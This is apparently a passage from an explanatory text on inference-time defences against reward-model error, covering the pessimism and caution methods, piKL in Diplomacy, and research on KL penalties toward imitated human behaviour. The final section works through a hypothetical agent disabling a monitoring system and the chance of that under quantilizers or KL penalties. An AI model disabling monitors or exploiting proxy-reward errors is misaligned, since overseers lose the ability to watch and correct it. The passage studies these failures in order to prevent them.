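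### Pessimism about the whole distribution

Pessimism means preferring an answer with a reliable score to one with a higher but doubtful score. A simple version subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score. In the earlier example, the easily judged answer had a score of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while the intricate proof had a score of 2 and a noise variance of 4. With a penalty of 1.5 standard deviations, the scores become −0.5 and −1, so the system chooses the easily judged answer.

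An ordinary reward model outputs no standard deviation, so an estimate of its uncertainty has to come from another source. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assumed only that the reward model is accurate on average over the base distribution, and limited how far selection can move from that distribution.

Their theory explains why tuning N is not enough. They prove a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy, in terms of ε, the reward model's typical error on answers from the base distribution. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more samples are likelier to include a good answer. The second grows as √N × ε, because more samples also make a large reward-model error more likely. Even with the best N, the worst-case shortfall is on the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves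 a multiple of ε. For ε = 0.001, leaving out constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method.

Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and use the scores to calculate a threshold t.
2. Give any answer that scores below t a weight of zero, and any other answer a weight of (score − t)/β. The user sets β, and the program chooses t so that the weights average 1.
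3. Draw new answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

An answer's weight is how many times more likely the selection makes it. If the proxy scores are percentiles and β = 0.125, the threshold is 0.5 and the weights rise steadily from 0 at the median to 4 at the top. Drawing more samples makes the threshold more accurate but does not strengthen the selection.

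This rule maximises the average proxy score minus β times a penalty called the chi-squared divergence. The penalty is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the base distribution, where the ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Because it squares the ratio, this penalty increases much more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a KL penalty can fail to give the best guarantee, whatever its strength.

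The table compares the methods so far on the evaluator that fails above the 95th percentile. Every method except the single draw and best-of-64 may make an answer at most four times as likely. The figures for the quantilizer and InferenceTimePessimism assume enough samples to follow each method's rule exactly.

| Method | Chance that the answer is worthless | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 5% | 0.451 |
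| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3 | 18% | 0.594 |
| Best-of-4 | 19% | 0.619 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.125 | 19% | 0.648 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 20% | 0.680 |
| Best-of-64 | 96% | 0.035 |

In this example, the size of the limit matters far more than the method that imposes it. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would return only worthless answers. The best β also depends on the reward model's error and on how well the base distribution covers good answers, and the user may know neither.

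Huang and colleagues tested their method on language models. On the GSM8K word problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy levelled off. They also prove that, for a fixed β, their method's performance can fall as the system draws more samples, but not below a set level.

### Caution about individual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limiting the whole distribution is too conservative because it treats all departures from the base distribution alike, including those where the reward model is still right. They note that Huang and colleagues' method seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They instead propose a method called caution, which estimates the uncertainty of each answer separately.

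The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning. To make an agent explore, researchers train a network to predict some feature of what the agent sees, and reward the agent for finding places where the prediction is poor, because those places are probably new. Caution penalises poor prediction instead:

1. The language model writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label them.
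2. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations for those answers.
3. When the system later selects among N answers, it measures how wrong the network's prediction is for each one. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those in training, so the reward model may be unreliable there.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result.

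Yu and colleagues tested caution on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. MATH-500 is a harder mathematics benchmark than GSM8K, and BBH-Hard contains difficult reasoning questions outside mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution penalty alone |
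|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%; 71.5% | 82.6%; 81.1% | 81.3%; 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%; 8.5% | 12.3%; 10.1% | 13.6%; 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3%; 1.7% | 18.5%; 11.0% | 22.9%; 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. Accuracy still fell 1.5 points after the peak, according to the table in Yu and colleagues' paper, although they describe it as improving steadily with N. The combination helped less on questions unlike those the predictor had trained on. On BBH-Hard, accuracy still fell 7.5 points by N = 512, and on MATH-500 the combination's advantage at the peak was 0.8 points, or about four problems.

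On both of these benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's scores and chose the most familiar-looking answer. Using the scores made the results worse, and the penalty was too weak to offset this. A stronger penalty might have helped, but choosing its strength for a new kind of question again requires some data on true values. On GSM8K, penalties of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar results, but a penalty of 0.2 left accuracy at 72.5% with 512 samples, barely higher than with the reward model alone.

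A familiar answer can be wrong. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while caution favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting. Caution would also penalise a correct proof that used an unusual method and miss the kinds of error that the model often makes.

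The method depends on the predictor doing poorly on unfamiliar answers. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately but made selection slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. The method adds a modest amount of computation, about as much per answer as running the reward model. Yu and colleagues also proved that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified mathematical setting, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that all of the reward model's errors lie in unfamiliar directions.

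### Staying close to human play

Planners can use the same kind of limit. In 2022, researchers at Meta applied a method called piKL to Diplomacy, a board game in which players must form alliances to win. The program first learned to imitate human players from records of their games. It then planned ahead, choosing each move with a probability proportional to

probability that a human would play it × e^(estimated value/λ)

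This is a tilted distribution with human play as its base. Suppose humans play one move 60% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the moves have estimated values of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. At λ = 0.1, the planner is about 22 times as likely to choose the common move as the rare one. At λ = 0.02, it is about 2.5 times as likely to choose the rare one. Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero used a version of this method to play well with people, who may not understand or trust a partner that plays strangely, rather than to prevent harm.

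Safety arguments for keeping a system close to human behaviour depend on an accurate model of that behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object that an agent can stay close to a learned imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. They studied agents trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, and proved that this penalty does not reliably control the behaviour of a sufficiently advanced agent.

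Suppose a trusted person would never disable a monitoring system, but a model imitating that person, trained on too little data to rule this out, gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer based on the person would never disable the system, but one based on the imitator, with q = 0.01, could do so 10% of the time. Under a KL penalty, an agent that always disabled the system would incur a penalty of about 6.9 nats, which might be outweighed if it could then earn a high score for a long time. Unfamiliar situations make this worse, because a well-calibrated imitator has to spread its predictions more widely there.

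Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly the failure their theory predicts, but when they fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, they found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. They also propose a theoretical alternative, replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An agent following that principle would leave the monitoring system alone if there were a real possibility that the person would do so. It would probably also have to give up many useful actions because the imitator was unsure whether the person would take them.
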